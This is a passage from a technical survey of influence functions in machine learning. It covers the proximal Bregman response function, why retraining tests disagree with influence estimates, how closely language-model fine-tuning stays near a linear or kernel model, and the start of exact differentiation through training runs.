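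The last test used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs. For two test images, the correlations were below 0.15. As a control, Basu and colleagues continued training for the same two epochs without removing any photographs. The loss on one of the test images fell by 0.68, probably far more than removing a single photograph could change it. The low correlations are therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of the influence scores, because continued training obscured the effect the scores were meant to predict.

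Fine-tuning also usually stops before convergence, so the same problem would affect a warm-start test of a fine-tuned language model. A researcher can avoid it more easily in this setting by rerunning a short fine-tuning job from the pretrained checkpoint with the same data order and number of steps. The findings on depth and width apply less directly, because they come from networks trained from random weights. Singular Hessians can still cause trouble, even with LoRA.

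### Repeating the Iris experiment

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, ran the Iris experiment 50 times for each network and found no significant effect of depth or width, though weight decay still helped. They attributed the earlier result to a lack of repetition. However, they computed influence only for the last layer and retrained only that layer. Training only the last layer of an ordinary classifier is a convex problem, however deep the network, so their result does not rule out an effect of depth when every layer is retrained.

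Their results on larger networks were closer to the original ones. Over ten repetitions on MNIST and CIFAR-10, only a small fully connected network on MNIST had a significant correlation, and accuracy fell sharply as the number of parameters grew.

Epifano and colleagues also questioned the test itself. They showed two cases with a Spearman correlation of about 0.85, but the predictions were close to the actual loss changes in only one of them and far off in the other. This matters for uses that need the size of the loss changes, but less for those that need only their ranking. They also tracked the test loss during warm-start retraining. It settled smoothly on Iris but jumped on MNIST, which suggests that the MNIST network had left its original minimum.

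Epifano and colleagues also suggest, less convincingly, that a first-order approximation may be too coarse for the small change in weight when one example is removed from a large dataset. A straight line fits a curve better over a shorter distance. The difficulty is measuring so small an effect above the noise of training. Removing one of 150 flowers changes its weight in the average loss by about 0.007, while removing one of MNIST's 60,000 digits changes it by about 0.00002. Fine-tuning datasets cover much of this range, from about 0.004 for each of the animal-welfare texts to 0.00002 for each of BERT's training examples.

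Epifano and colleagues conclude that flawed tests cannot show that influence functions are inaccurate. The same tests cannot show that they are accurate either.

### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, accepted that influence functions often fail to predict retraining and asked what they predict instead. They began with cold-start retraining and changed it in five steps until they arrived at the influence estimate:

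1. **Warm start.** Begin at the trained parameters θˢ instead of the initial weights. A network with many good minima may end up in a different one.
2. **Proximity.** Penalise movement away from θˢ. Adding damping to the Hessian has this effect.
3. **Non-convergence.** Replace the training loss with a loss that θˢ already minimises, so that the parameters have no reason to move unless the weight of *z* changes.
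4. **Linearisation.** Replace the resulting change in the parameters with its first-order approximation.
5. **Solver.** Compute that approximation with an iterative method that stops early.

The proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF, is the result of the first three steps. Let yᵢ(θ) be the model's outputs on training example *i*, and let ε be the weight taken away from *z*, so that ε = 1/*n* removes it. The PBRF is the solution of

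$$\theta(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i\big(y_i(\theta),y_i(\theta^s)\big)-\varepsilon L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2$$

The first term penalises changes to the model's outputs on the training data. It uses the Bregman divergence of the loss,

$$D_i(y,y^s)=L_i(y)-L_i(y^s)-\nabla L_i(y^s)^\top(y-y^s)$$

which is the height of the loss at *y* above the tangent drawn at *y*ˢ. For a squared-error loss of ½(y − t)², the divergence is ½(y − yˢ)², and the label *t* drops out. For the usual language-model loss, it measures how far the predicted probabilities have moved from those of the trained model. The model therefore has to keep its old predictions, whether or not they were correct.

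The second term rewards a higher loss on *z*, which pushes the model away from what it learned from *z*. The third keeps the parameters close to θˢ, and λ is the damping constant.

The three numbers from the first section show what this does when training stops early. Suppose training on 1, 2 and 6 stops at θ = 2, before it reaches the mean of 3. With λ = 0, the changes from θ = 2 are:

| Number removed | Warm-start retraining to convergence | PBRF | Influence estimate |
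|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.00 | +0.50 | +0.33 |
| 2 | +1.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 6 | −0.50 | −2.00 | −1.33 |

Every change in the retraining column includes a shift of +1 that would have happened without removing any number, because further training moves θ from 2 to 3. The PBRF excludes this shift, but it still differs from the effect of retraining without the number, because it depends on the gradient of each number's loss at θ = 2, where training stopped. Retraining without the number would change the converged mean by +1, +0.5 or −1.5, depending on which number is removed.

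### Why damped influence estimates approximate it

When ε = 0, the first and third terms are zero at θˢ and never negative, so the trained parameters exactly minimize the new objective, even if training was unfinished.

Now move the parameters by a small amount Δ. Let Jᵢ be the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs on example *i* with respect to the parameters, and let Hᵢ be the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. The outputs change by about JᵢΔ, and the average divergence grows by about ½ΔᵀGΔ, where

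$$G=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J_i^\top H_i J_i$$

This matrix is the Gauss-Newton Hessian. Replacing the loss on *z* with its straight-line approximation leaves

$$\tfrac12\Delta^\top G\Delta-\varepsilon\nabla L(z,\theta^s)^\top\Delta+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\Delta\|^2$$

and setting its gradient to zero gives

$$\Delta=\varepsilon\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^s)$$

This is the damped influence formula with G in place of the full Hessian. G has no negative curvature when the loss is convex in the outputs, as the usual losses are, so any positive λ makes the damped matrix invertible. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the formula is the exact influence for the PBRF. It gives the exact slope at ε = 0, and the only error comes from using that slope over the step of 1/*n* needed to remove an example.

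### How the gap to retraining divides

For each model, Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training examples one at a time and carried out all five steps. They measured each step by how far it moved the model's outputs on the training data.

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Cancer and Diabetes | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
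| Small network, Concrete | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Small network, Energy | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Small network, MNIST | 0.208 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Small network, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 7.434 | 5.393 | 3.748 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
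| VGG13, MNIST | 7.389 | 4.872 | 8.601 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The first three columns reflect changes in what is being estimated, and only the last two are errors in estimating it. The four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 followed the same pattern, with proximity gaps of 4.4 to 6.5, non-convergence gaps of 2.9 to 6.0, and linearisation errors of at most 0.001.

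The transformer, a two-layer language model trained for ten epochs, is the closest of these to a fine-tuned language model. The first three steps make up about 95% of its total, but its linearisation and solver errors are the largest in the table, so the near-zero errors of the image models may not carry over to fine-tuned language models.

Bae and colleagues also compared predicted changes in test loss, because these distances do not show whether the scores rank examples correctly. Across five networks on MNIST, the Spearman correlation with influence estimates ranged from −0.08 to 0.12 for cold-start retraining, from −0.51 to 0.58 for warm-start retraining, and from 0.52 to 0.99 for the PBRF. They did not report such correlations for the transformer.

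Part of the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining came from the length of the retraining runs. Counting the original training, both the warm-start and cold-start models trained for one and a half times the original number of epochs, so neither isolates the effect of removing an example from a run of the original length. In another experiment, Bae and colleagues continued training both with and without the example, then added the difference between the two sets of parameters to the original model's parameters. This raised the Pearson correlation with influence estimates from 0.21 to 0.73 on MNIST and from 0.05 to 0.69 on FashionMNIST. The PBRF's correlation on MNIST was 0.98.

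The non-convergence gap should matter in fine-tuning because training stops early. The warm-start gap may be smaller, since both the original run and the rerun begin at the same pretrained weights, but these experiments did not test that. In either setting, the user chooses the amount of damping. In an ablation on MNIST, more damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap, so it can bring influence estimates closer to the PBRF while moving them further from the results of retraining.

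### Influence that fades during training

*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) examined five assumptions behind influence methods and concluded that only one seriously limits them.

The first is convexity. They proved that if the Hessian at a minimum is invertible, a slightly reweighted loss has its own minimum nearby, where the influence function predicts. The training loss doesn't need to be convex anywhere else. But retraining isn't guaranteed to reach that minimum.

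The second is that the Hessian can be inverted stably. In their ResNet, the most negative curvature was about −5, while the regularisation was around 0.0001, far too small to cancel it. They recommend keeping only the directions with the largest absolute curvature. The choice of solver can matter just as much. The widely used conjugate gradient method, which assumes positive curvature, gave correlations around zero in all their experiments, so they switched to a solver without this assumption.

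The next two concern the path of training. Changing one step changes the parameters at which every later step computes its gradient, but the usual formula ignores the path and TracIn treats its steps as independent. Schioppa and colleagues add the missing term, which leads to the same kind of recursion as unrolling.

The remaining assumption is that the final parameters change roughly in proportion to ε. Let S be the sum of the learning rates over all the steps so far. They proved that the distance between the perturbed and unperturbed runs is at most

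$$C\varepsilon S\left(1+e^{2AS}\right)$$

where C limits how much the reweighting changes the gradient, and A limits how quickly the loss and its gradient vary with the parameters. The exponential allows small differences to compound. In a direction of negative curvature, each step multiplies the distance between the runs by slightly more than one. At 1.001 per step, the distance grows 2.7 times in 1,000 steps and 148 times in 5,000. Positive curvature has the opposite effect, as in the analysis by Mlodozeniec and colleagues.

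Real runs may diverge more slowly than an upper bound allows, so Schioppa and colleagues measured the divergence. They took a partly trained model, gave 16 training examples extra weight ε, and continued training with and without the extra weight, using the same batches in the same order. The distance between the two runs grew exponentially, both for BERT fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences and for a ResNet trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The rate of growth depended on ε. If the response were proportional to ε, the rate would be the same for every value of ε, so this is evidence that the first-order approximation no longer held.

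They then tested the scores themselves by continuing training from a checkpoint with slightly less weight on one of 32 training examples and recording how the loss changed on 16 test examples. For BERT, scores computed at the starting checkpoint correlated well with these changes after a few steps, but the correlation soon fell and then stayed near zero. For the ResNet, TracIn's correlation peaked at only about 0.3 and fell more slowly. T5, another pretrained language model, showed the same decline as BERT after fine-tuning.

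Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence functions can predict the effect of only a limited number of further training steps. Their result is more relevant to fine-tuned language models than the earlier image experiments, but their test was hard. They reduced the example's weight by 1/100 at every step. If the batch loss is an average, this is 500 times the weight of one of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so the response could become nonlinear much sooner than after a single removal. The scores also came from the start of the run, so they could not account for what happened later. Unrolling through the whole run might still have worked.

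### Correcting errors in a few steps

Even if influence lasts for only a few steps, those steps may be enough to correct a mistake. For each misclassified test example, Schioppa and colleagues found the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong prediction, changed their labels to the test example's correct label, and fine-tuned on them for at most 50 steps. Alternatively, they fine-tuned on the 50 examples that most opposed the prediction, leaving the labels unchanged.

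On BERT, both methods corrected many more errors than relabelling random examples from the wrongly predicted class. On the ResNet, relabelling raised the success rate by only 2% over that baseline, and fine-tuning on opposing examples did not work well.

These datasets had few wrong labels, so relabelling usually made a correct label wrong. The experiment therefore shows that the scores can find examples that quickly change the model's predictions, but not that those examples caused the original mistake. A smaller experiment on toxic comments came closer to real debugging because its training examples were mislabelled. With only 14 pairs, correcting the label of the matching example fixed a prediction in 3.0 steps on average, compared with 5.1 when the researchers shuffled the pairs.

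### Is the PBRF a useful target?

Someone deciding which examples to delete wants to know how a model trained without them would behave. The PBRF instead starts from a model already trained on them and raises its loss on one example while keeping its other predictions as stable as possible. Partly undoing what the model learned from an example may not produce the same model as never training on it. If the model learned a habit from that example that now affects its answers to thousands of other prompts, the PBRF penalizes changes to those answers.

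The high correlations with the PBRF do not answer this objection. Bae and colleagues built the PBRF by adding the influence formula's assumptions to retraining one at a time, so agreement shows that the remaining numerical errors are small, not that the PBRF is a useful target. Schioppa and colleagues also object that the argument still depends on convexity, whereas their own analysis covers Hessians with negative curvature.

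One reply is that many uses of influence functions do not require predicting the result of retraining. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of a set of MNIST digits and ranked the digits by the PBRF's estimate of each one's effect on its own loss. The top 20% contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, and influence functions did similarly well. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) uses the PBRF similarly. In that paper, a large score indicates that the model could fit a piece of text only by giving up predictions it otherwise makes consistently. For both purposes, a comparison with the existing model may be more useful than a prediction about a retrained one.

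Grosse and colleagues adopted the PBRF as the stated target of their work on large language models. Researchers can compute the PBRF and compare an approximation with it, which helps them improve a solver. A more accurate solver brings the score closer to the PBRF, but not necessarily closer to the result of retraining.

Another argument is that influence functions are directly connected to retraining through the link to unrolling that Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved. This weakens the claim that the formula can estimate only the PBRF, though the proof may not cover short fine-tuning runs.

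Some of the researchers who proposed the PBRF later returned to predicting the results of retraining. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls the connection between influence functions and such predictions "tenuous" for neural networks. It introduces a method designed to account for unfinished and multi-stage training, and tests it by retraining models without groups of examples. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) also notes that the standard fixes move the target away from the leave-one-out effect. Anyone who plans to change a dataset therefore needs evidence from retraining, even if the scores match the PBRF well.

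### Target, estimate and test

In Bae and colleagues' experiments, most of the mismatch came from comparing influence estimates with retrained models. Influence functions described a small change to an existing model, while the retrained models had trained for longer and sometimes reached different minima. A more accurate matrix inverse would barely have reduced the mismatch.

The error came from the estimate when a solver assumed positive curvature that the network did not have, and when scores from one checkpoint were used to predict the effect of a large reweighting over many later steps. The drop from 0.97 to 0.51 on Iris is harder to classify. Basu and colleagues used the exact Hessian, which rules out a crude solver as the cause, but the damping they added changed the target, and the formula also gave inaccurate predictions of the size of the parameter change.

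The ImageNet result was mainly a failure of the test, because two more epochs of training on the full dataset changed the loss so much. The apparent effect of depth in the Iris experiments may also have been a failure of the test, since it did not appear when the experiment was repeated, but the repeat changed too much of the method to be sure. Accuracy on larger image networks was still poor on repetition, though these experiments cannot show how much of that came from the influence scores and how much from warm-start retraining.

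## How close fine-tuning is to a linear model

Most early failures of influence functions were in networks trained from random weights, which usually move far from their starting values during training. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights and often changes them only slightly. If the change is small enough, the fine-tuned model is almost a linear function of its parameters, and several objections to influence functions no longer apply.

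### Expanding around the pretrained weights

Let f(x;θ) be one of the model's outputs on the input x, such as the logit of a possible next token, which is its score before the model turns scores into probabilities. If θ₀ is the vector of pretrained weights, the first-order expansion is

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla f(x;\theta_0)^\top(\theta-\theta_0)$$

The right-hand side is the linearised model. It is linear in the parameters, though it can still depend on the text x in a complicated way. Its leading error is

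$$\tfrac12(\theta-\theta_0)^\top\nabla^2 f(x;\theta_0)(\theta-\theta_0)$$

If the parameters move half as far in the same direction, the linear term halves but this error falls to a quarter, so the approximation is more accurate when the movement is small.

Now take one plain gradient step on a training input x′. Let χ be the derivative of its loss with respect to the output. The step moves the parameters by −ηχ∇f(x′;θ₀), which changes the output on x by about −ηχK(x,x′), where

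$$K(x,x')=\nabla f(x;\theta_0)^\top\nabla f(x';\theta_0)$$

K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It describes how a training step on one input changes the output for another. For a single output, the gradient dot product is the product of K, χ for the query, and χ for the training example.

A training run is in the kernel regime if the linearised model tracks the real one and the gradients of the outputs barely change. Fine-tuning then amounts to kernel regression. With squared loss, a small penalty σ, training inputs X and targets Y, the fine-tuned model is

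$$f(x)=f(x;\theta_0)+K(x,X)\,[K(X,X)+\sigma I]^{-1}\,(Y-f(X;\theta_0))$$

Each new prediction is the pretrained one plus a weighted sum of the pretrained model's errors on the fine-tuning data.

In the linear regime, the usual training losses are convex in the parameters, so negative curvature cannot occur. The Gauss-Newton Hessian equals the true Hessian because the second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters are zero. Flat directions also become harmless, since no training example has a gradient along a direction that leaves every training output unchanged. Stopping early remains a problem because a linear model can also be undertrained.

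### Linear in the parameters, or linear in the data

It is tempting to conclude that the effects of training examples simply add up in the kernel regime, but they don't. Take a model whose outputs are exactly linear, f(x) = φ(x)ᵀθ, and fit it with squared loss. If example *i* has weight wᵢ, the solution is

$$\hat\theta(w)=\Big(\sum_i w_i\varphi_i\varphi_i^\top+\sigma I\Big)^{-1}\sum_i w_i\varphi_i y_i$$

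The weights also appear inside the inverse, so the predictions are not linear in them. Let M be the matrix inside the inverse when every weight is 1, and let *r* be the target for *z* minus the model's prediction. Removing *z* changes the prediction for the query by exactly

$$-\frac{\varphi_q^\top M^{-1}\varphi_z\,r}{1-h},\qquad h=\varphi_z^\top M^{-1}\varphi_z$$

The influence function gives only the numerator. The quantity *h* is the leverage of *z*, which measures how much the fit at *z* depends on *z* itself. In the earlier example with 1, 2 and 6, each number has a leverage of 1/3, so removing one changes the mean by 1.5 times the estimate. Examples also interact. If two identical examples each have a leverage of 0.4, removing one has about 1.7 times the predicted effect, and removing both has five times the predicted effect.

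Cross-entropy, the usual language-model loss, is another source of nonlinearity. In a choice between two tokens, an example contributes p(1 − p)φφᵀ to the Hessian, where *p* is the predicted probability of one of them and φ is the gradient of the output. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. An example whose p rises from 0.5 to 0.99 during fine-tuning therefore loses 96% of its contribution to the Hessian, even if φ never changes. An inverse Hessian computed at the pretrained weights would be out of date by the end of the run.

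Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, analyse linearity in the data directly. They expand the test loss to second order in the weights on groups of training data, which gives an influence score for each group and a matrix of interactions between groups. They then compare the influence scores with the coefficients of an additive model fitted to the losses after training on random subsets of the groups. The two match only when the interactions are small. If each group has probability one half of being in a subset, its coefficient differs from its influence score by about half the sum of its row in the interaction matrix.

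In a logistic regression on 455 breast cancer records, influence scores correlated at 0.97 with the results of leave-one-out retraining. Interactions between training groups mattered more when a two-layer transformer learned to compute a² + ab + b² modulo 97. An additive model of the groups achieved an LDS of 0.44, compared with 0.52 for a model that allowed interactions.

### Prompted fine-tuning on 14 tasks

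*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) tested whether real fine-tuning enters the kernel regime. The experiments used RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model that fills in missing words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per class. Each input came with a prompt. For example, a film review was followed by "It was" and a blank, and the model chose between "great" and "terrible" to fill it.

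The prompt turns the task into something the model already does. Malladi and colleagues assume that the derivative χ on a well-prompted task shrinks to zero as pretrained models get wider, before any fine-tuning. Under this assumption, they prove that fine-tuning approaches the kernel regime, because a model that starts out nearly right has little to change. The assumption fails for a randomly initialised classifier on top of the model. Even when they trained the classifier first, kernel regression without a prompt trailed fine-tuning by up to 16 percentage points on tasks where it trailed by only 3 points with a prompt.

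The table shows average test accuracy for six of the tasks with 64 examples per class, using prompts and plain stochastic gradient descent.

| Task | Fine-tuning | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| AG News (news topic) | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 68.7 | 60.4 |
| SNLI (the same question) | 77.3 | 65.5 |
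| TREC (type of question) | 93.2 | 77.8 |

Similar accuracy doesn't prove that the two procedures work in the same way, so Malladi and colleagues also measured linearity directly. They required the linearised model to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the average relative change in the kernel's entries to be below 2. Eight of the 14 tasks consistently met these criteria. The hand-chosen thresholds are lenient, since half of the improvement can be missing and an entry of the kernel can triple. Fine-tuning that meets them broadly resembles a linear model, but perhaps not closely enough for accurate influence scores.

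TREC, MNLI, SNLI, QNLI and MPQA consistently failed. Malladi and colleagues suspect the prompts were the cause. TREC's prompt was only a colon, and the prompts for MNLI and SNLI put "Maybe" between two sentences, which was ungrammatical. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the pretrained model scored well above chance on MNLI and SNLI, where kernel regression struggled, and close to chance on QNLI and RTE, where kernel regression often succeeded.

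Malladi and colleagues also derived a kernel for Adam. Early in training, with a small learning rate, Adam moves each parameter by about the same amount and uses little more than the sign of its gradient. The kernel then becomes

$$K_{\text{sign}}(x,x')=\nabla f(x;\theta_0)^\top\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla f(x';\theta_0)\big)$$

The choice of kernel can change which examples appear influential. Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 1), and two training examples have gradients (10, 0.1) and (1, 1). The ordinary kernel gives them scores of 10.1 and 2, while the sign kernel gives both a score of 2. The derivation assumes one example per batch and covers only early training. Malladi and colleagues cite concurrent work that found no kernel describes later training with Adam when batches are large.

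### Bounds on the error

Theory provides weaker support for large models. As *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) notes, the standard proof covers infinitely wide networks with random initial weights and squared loss, while the support for pretrained language models is empirical. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (Sun and Raskutti, 2026) extends the proof to transformers that start from pretrained weights. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its bound on the linearisation error is inversely proportional to the square root of the width, so quadrupling the width halves the bound. But the extension assumes a regression task, plain gradient descent with a learning rate that shrinks with width, and a non-standard scaling of attention, and it does not estimate the error for any particular model.

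Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, bound the gap in terms of quantities that vary from one run to another. They add a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to keep the model near its pretrained weights. Let E be the size of the pretrained model's error on the fine-tuning data. Let C₁ limit how quickly the outputs change with the parameters, and C₂ how quickly their gradients change. After training for time *t*, the fine-tuned and linearised outputs differ by at most

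$$2C_1^2E\left(\frac{4C_2E}{\lambda}+1\right)\left(t-\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}\right)$$

As λ approaches zero, the bound becomes 4C₁²C₂E²t², so doubling either the initial error E or the training time t quadruples it. The proof assumes squared loss and gradient descent, and the parameters must stay within the region where C₁ and C₂ apply.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues then measured the gap for RoBERTa-base fine-tuned with rank-8 LoRA, cross-entropy loss and AdamW, a common variant of Adam. KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical.

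| Task | Penalty λ | Distance moved | Output gap | KL divergence | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 0.11 | 74.6 |
| CoLA | 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 0.21 | 79.7 |
| SST-2 | 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 0.32 | 89.3 |
| SST-2 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 0.58 | 92.4 |
| SST-2 | 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 0.54 | 91.6 |

A strong penalty brought the model closer to its linearisation but reduced its accuracy somewhat. Increasing the penalty did not always bring the two closer. Without a penalty, the SST-2 model moved furthest from its pretrained weights but ended up closer to its linearisation than with λ = 0.1. The gaps are also substantial. In a two-class task, a KL divergence of 0.5 is about the difference between a 95% confident prediction and a coin flip. Linearisation may explain some features of these runs, but it doesn't reproduce their predictions closely.

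### Errors measured on larger models

Zhang and colleagues report errors that look much smaller. On four language models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, the error of the first-order expansion ranged from 0.07% to 1.8%. The largest error was for Llama-3.1-8B on SST-2, and the smallest was for CodeLlama-34B on the same task.

These figures are weak evidence about fine-tuning for two reasons. First, the error is measured relative to the output rather than to the change in the output. If fine-tuning moves a logit from 20 to 20.2, an error of 1% is as large as the whole change. Second, the tests involved no fine-tuning. For these tasks, Zhang and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed, changed the examples in the prompt, and expanded the output around the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens. They did expand in the weights for smaller networks, where the errors were 1.0%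 on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on modular arithmetic, but those errors were also relative to the output.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests the linear approximation more directly. The researchers took released models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, linearised each one around the model it was fine-tuned from, and applied the actual weight change to the linearised model. For two reasoning models produced by supervised fine-tuning, the KL divergence between the real and linearised models was 12.7 and 17.9. A divergence of 12.7 means that outputs sampled from the fine-tuned model are, by geometric mean, more than 300,000 times less probable under the linearised one. For four models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own correct answers, the divergence was between 0.04 and 0.13.

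Nguyen and colleagues also compared the NTK before and after fine-tuning on 256 examples. It changed little under reinforcement learning and far more under supervised fine-tuning. The small divergences still call for some caution, because if reinforcement learning barely changed the probabilities of most tokens, the original model would also be a good approximation, without any linear term. The supervised result is harder to dismiss, and it means that linearity can't be assumed for supervised fine-tuning in general. But it comes from extensive training that turned general or mathematical models into reasoning models, so a short run on a few hundred examples could still behave linearly.

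### Can attention reach the kernel regime?

In *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width*, Minoza, Medina and Ibañez (2026) argue that attention, the part of a transformer that combines information across tokens, prevents kernel behaviour. They study a simplified version with no trainable parameters, which maps a data matrix X to XXᵀX and feeds the result to a small network. This mapping cubes the condition number (the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue) of the data's similarity matrix. They calculate that the network would need a width of more than 10²⁴ to approach its infinite-width kernel on MNIST, and more than 10²⁹ on CIFAR-10.

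In their experiments on CIFAR-10, widening an ordinary network from 16 to 4,096 units reduced its distance from the kernel prediction from 246 to 57, while widening a network with attention increased the distance from 3.7 to 12.6. This trend supports their argument, although the network with attention was closer to its kernel prediction at every width they list. Their main argument derives the required width from an upper bound on the error. Such a bound normally shows that a width is sufficient but doesn't show that smaller widths fail.

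The larger difficulty is that Minoza and colleagues studied a different question from the one fine-tuning raises. They trained from random weights and measured the distance to an infinitely wide network. Their model's attention also mixes all the training images together, whereas a language model's attention mixes tokens within a text. A fine-tuned model can be far from any infinite-width limit and still stay close to the linear expansion around its own pretrained weights. Influence scores use gradients from the actual model, so they need only this local form of linearity.

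The BERT experiments by Schioppa and colleagues are stronger evidence against the kernel regime. In those experiments, putting extra weight on a few examples made two runs diverge exponentially with the number of steps. In a linear model with a convex loss and small enough gradient steps, the distance between the runs would grow at most in proportion to the number of steps. Removing a single example might not cause exponential divergence, though.

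### What to measure in a fine-tuning run

The most informative check is the error of the expansion on held-out queries, divided by the change that fine-tuning made:

$$\frac{\|f(q;\theta_T)-f(q;\theta_0)-\nabla f(q;\theta_0)^\top(\theta_T-\theta_0)\|}{\|f(q;\theta_T)-f(q;\theta_0)\|}$$

Here θ_T is the final set of weights. A value of 0.1 means the error is a tenth the size of the change, while a value near 1 means the linear term is no more accurate than assuming no change. Software can compute the linear term for a query without storing its full gradient, using about as much compute as a few forward passes. The average error can be small even when some queries have large errors, so the error is worth checking on the queries one intends to attribute. It doesn't measure leverage, so a small error doesn't guarantee accurate predictions when a lot of data is removed.

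The distance from the pretrained weights is even easier to compute, but the SST-2 results show that it's a poor guide by itself. The number of changed parameters can also be misleading. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the supervised run with the largest divergence left 69.5% of the parameters unchanged, while a reinforcement-learning run with a divergence of 0.125 left only 45.5% unchanged.

The last check compares gradients at the first and last checkpoints. It should use the gradients of the outputs, because the gradient of the loss shrinks as the model learns an example, even in a perfectly linear model. One can compute the NTK on a small sample at both checkpoints and compare the two, as Malladi and colleagues did. If the entries have changed a lot, gradients from either checkpoint will poorly approximate those at the other end of the run.

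### LoRA, learning rate and new knowledge

Malladi and colleagues prove that LoRA is in the kernel regime whenever full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent is, and that the two have nearly the same kernel if LoRA's rank is high enough. At the start of training, only one of LoRA's two matrices has a nonzero gradient, and that gradient is a random projection of the full one, which approximately preserves dot products. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for a simplified linear network. Neither result shows that LoRA is in the kernel regime when full fine-tuning is not.

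LoRA also introduces a nonlinearity of its own, because it multiplies two trainable matrices. If A starts at A₀ and B starts at zero, the change in the weight matrix is

$$BA=BA_0+B(A-A_0)$$

A first-order expansion includes the first term and omits the second. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) similarly splits each training step into linear updates, which change one matrix with the other held fixed, and a multiplicative update, which depends on changes in both. Anyone who saves A₀ can compare the sizes of the two terms directly. If the second is not much smaller than the first, the expansion around the starting point will be inaccurate even if the rest of the network is linear.

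Higher learning rates tend to push a run out of the kernel regime. On AG News, kernel regression matched the performance of fine-tuning, but fine-tuning with Adam did not show kernel behaviour. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a very small learning rate would have solved the task, but their search for the best accuracy selected a larger one. LoRA works best with higher learning rates than full fine-tuning, so training few parameters doesn't guarantee a small change in the model.

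New knowledge should have a similar effect because the model starts with a larger error. In Tomihari and Sato's linear approximation, the change in the model's hidden features is proportional to the learning rate and to the gap between each label and its predicted probability. That gap is 0.1 if the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, and 0.99 if the probability is 0.01. A training example with an unfamiliar fact therefore changes the features about ten times as much as one with a familiar fact. The bound by Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also grows with the initial error. The closest measurement comes from reinforcement learning, where Nguyen and colleagues found that the linear approximation began to break down during prolonged training on problems the model found hard.

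## How large a data change a first-order prediction can carry

A first-order prediction can fail because the derivative is inaccurate or because the data change is too large for a linear approximation. Most early tests of influence functions measured the two errors together. Separating them requires computing the derivative exactly for a real training run, so that any remaining error comes from the size of the change.

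### Differentiating through the training run

MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, treats a training run as a function from the weights on the training examples to the final model's loss on the query. A weight of 1 keeps an example and a weight of 0 removes it. With the data order and every other random choice fixed, the same weights always give the same loss. Each training step is differentiable, so the chain rule gives the exact derivative of the loss with respect to each weight.

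The calculation starts at the end of training. Let Δₜ be the rate at which the final query loss changes with the parameters at step *t*. At the last step, this is the query's ordinary gradient. For plain gradient descent on the summed loss of each batch, with Hessian Hₜ, each earlier value follows from the later one:

$$\Delta_t=(I-\eta_tH_t)\,\Delta_{t+1}$$

An example *z* in that batch contributes

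$$\beta_t(z)=-\eta_t\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t)^\top\Delta_{t+1}$$

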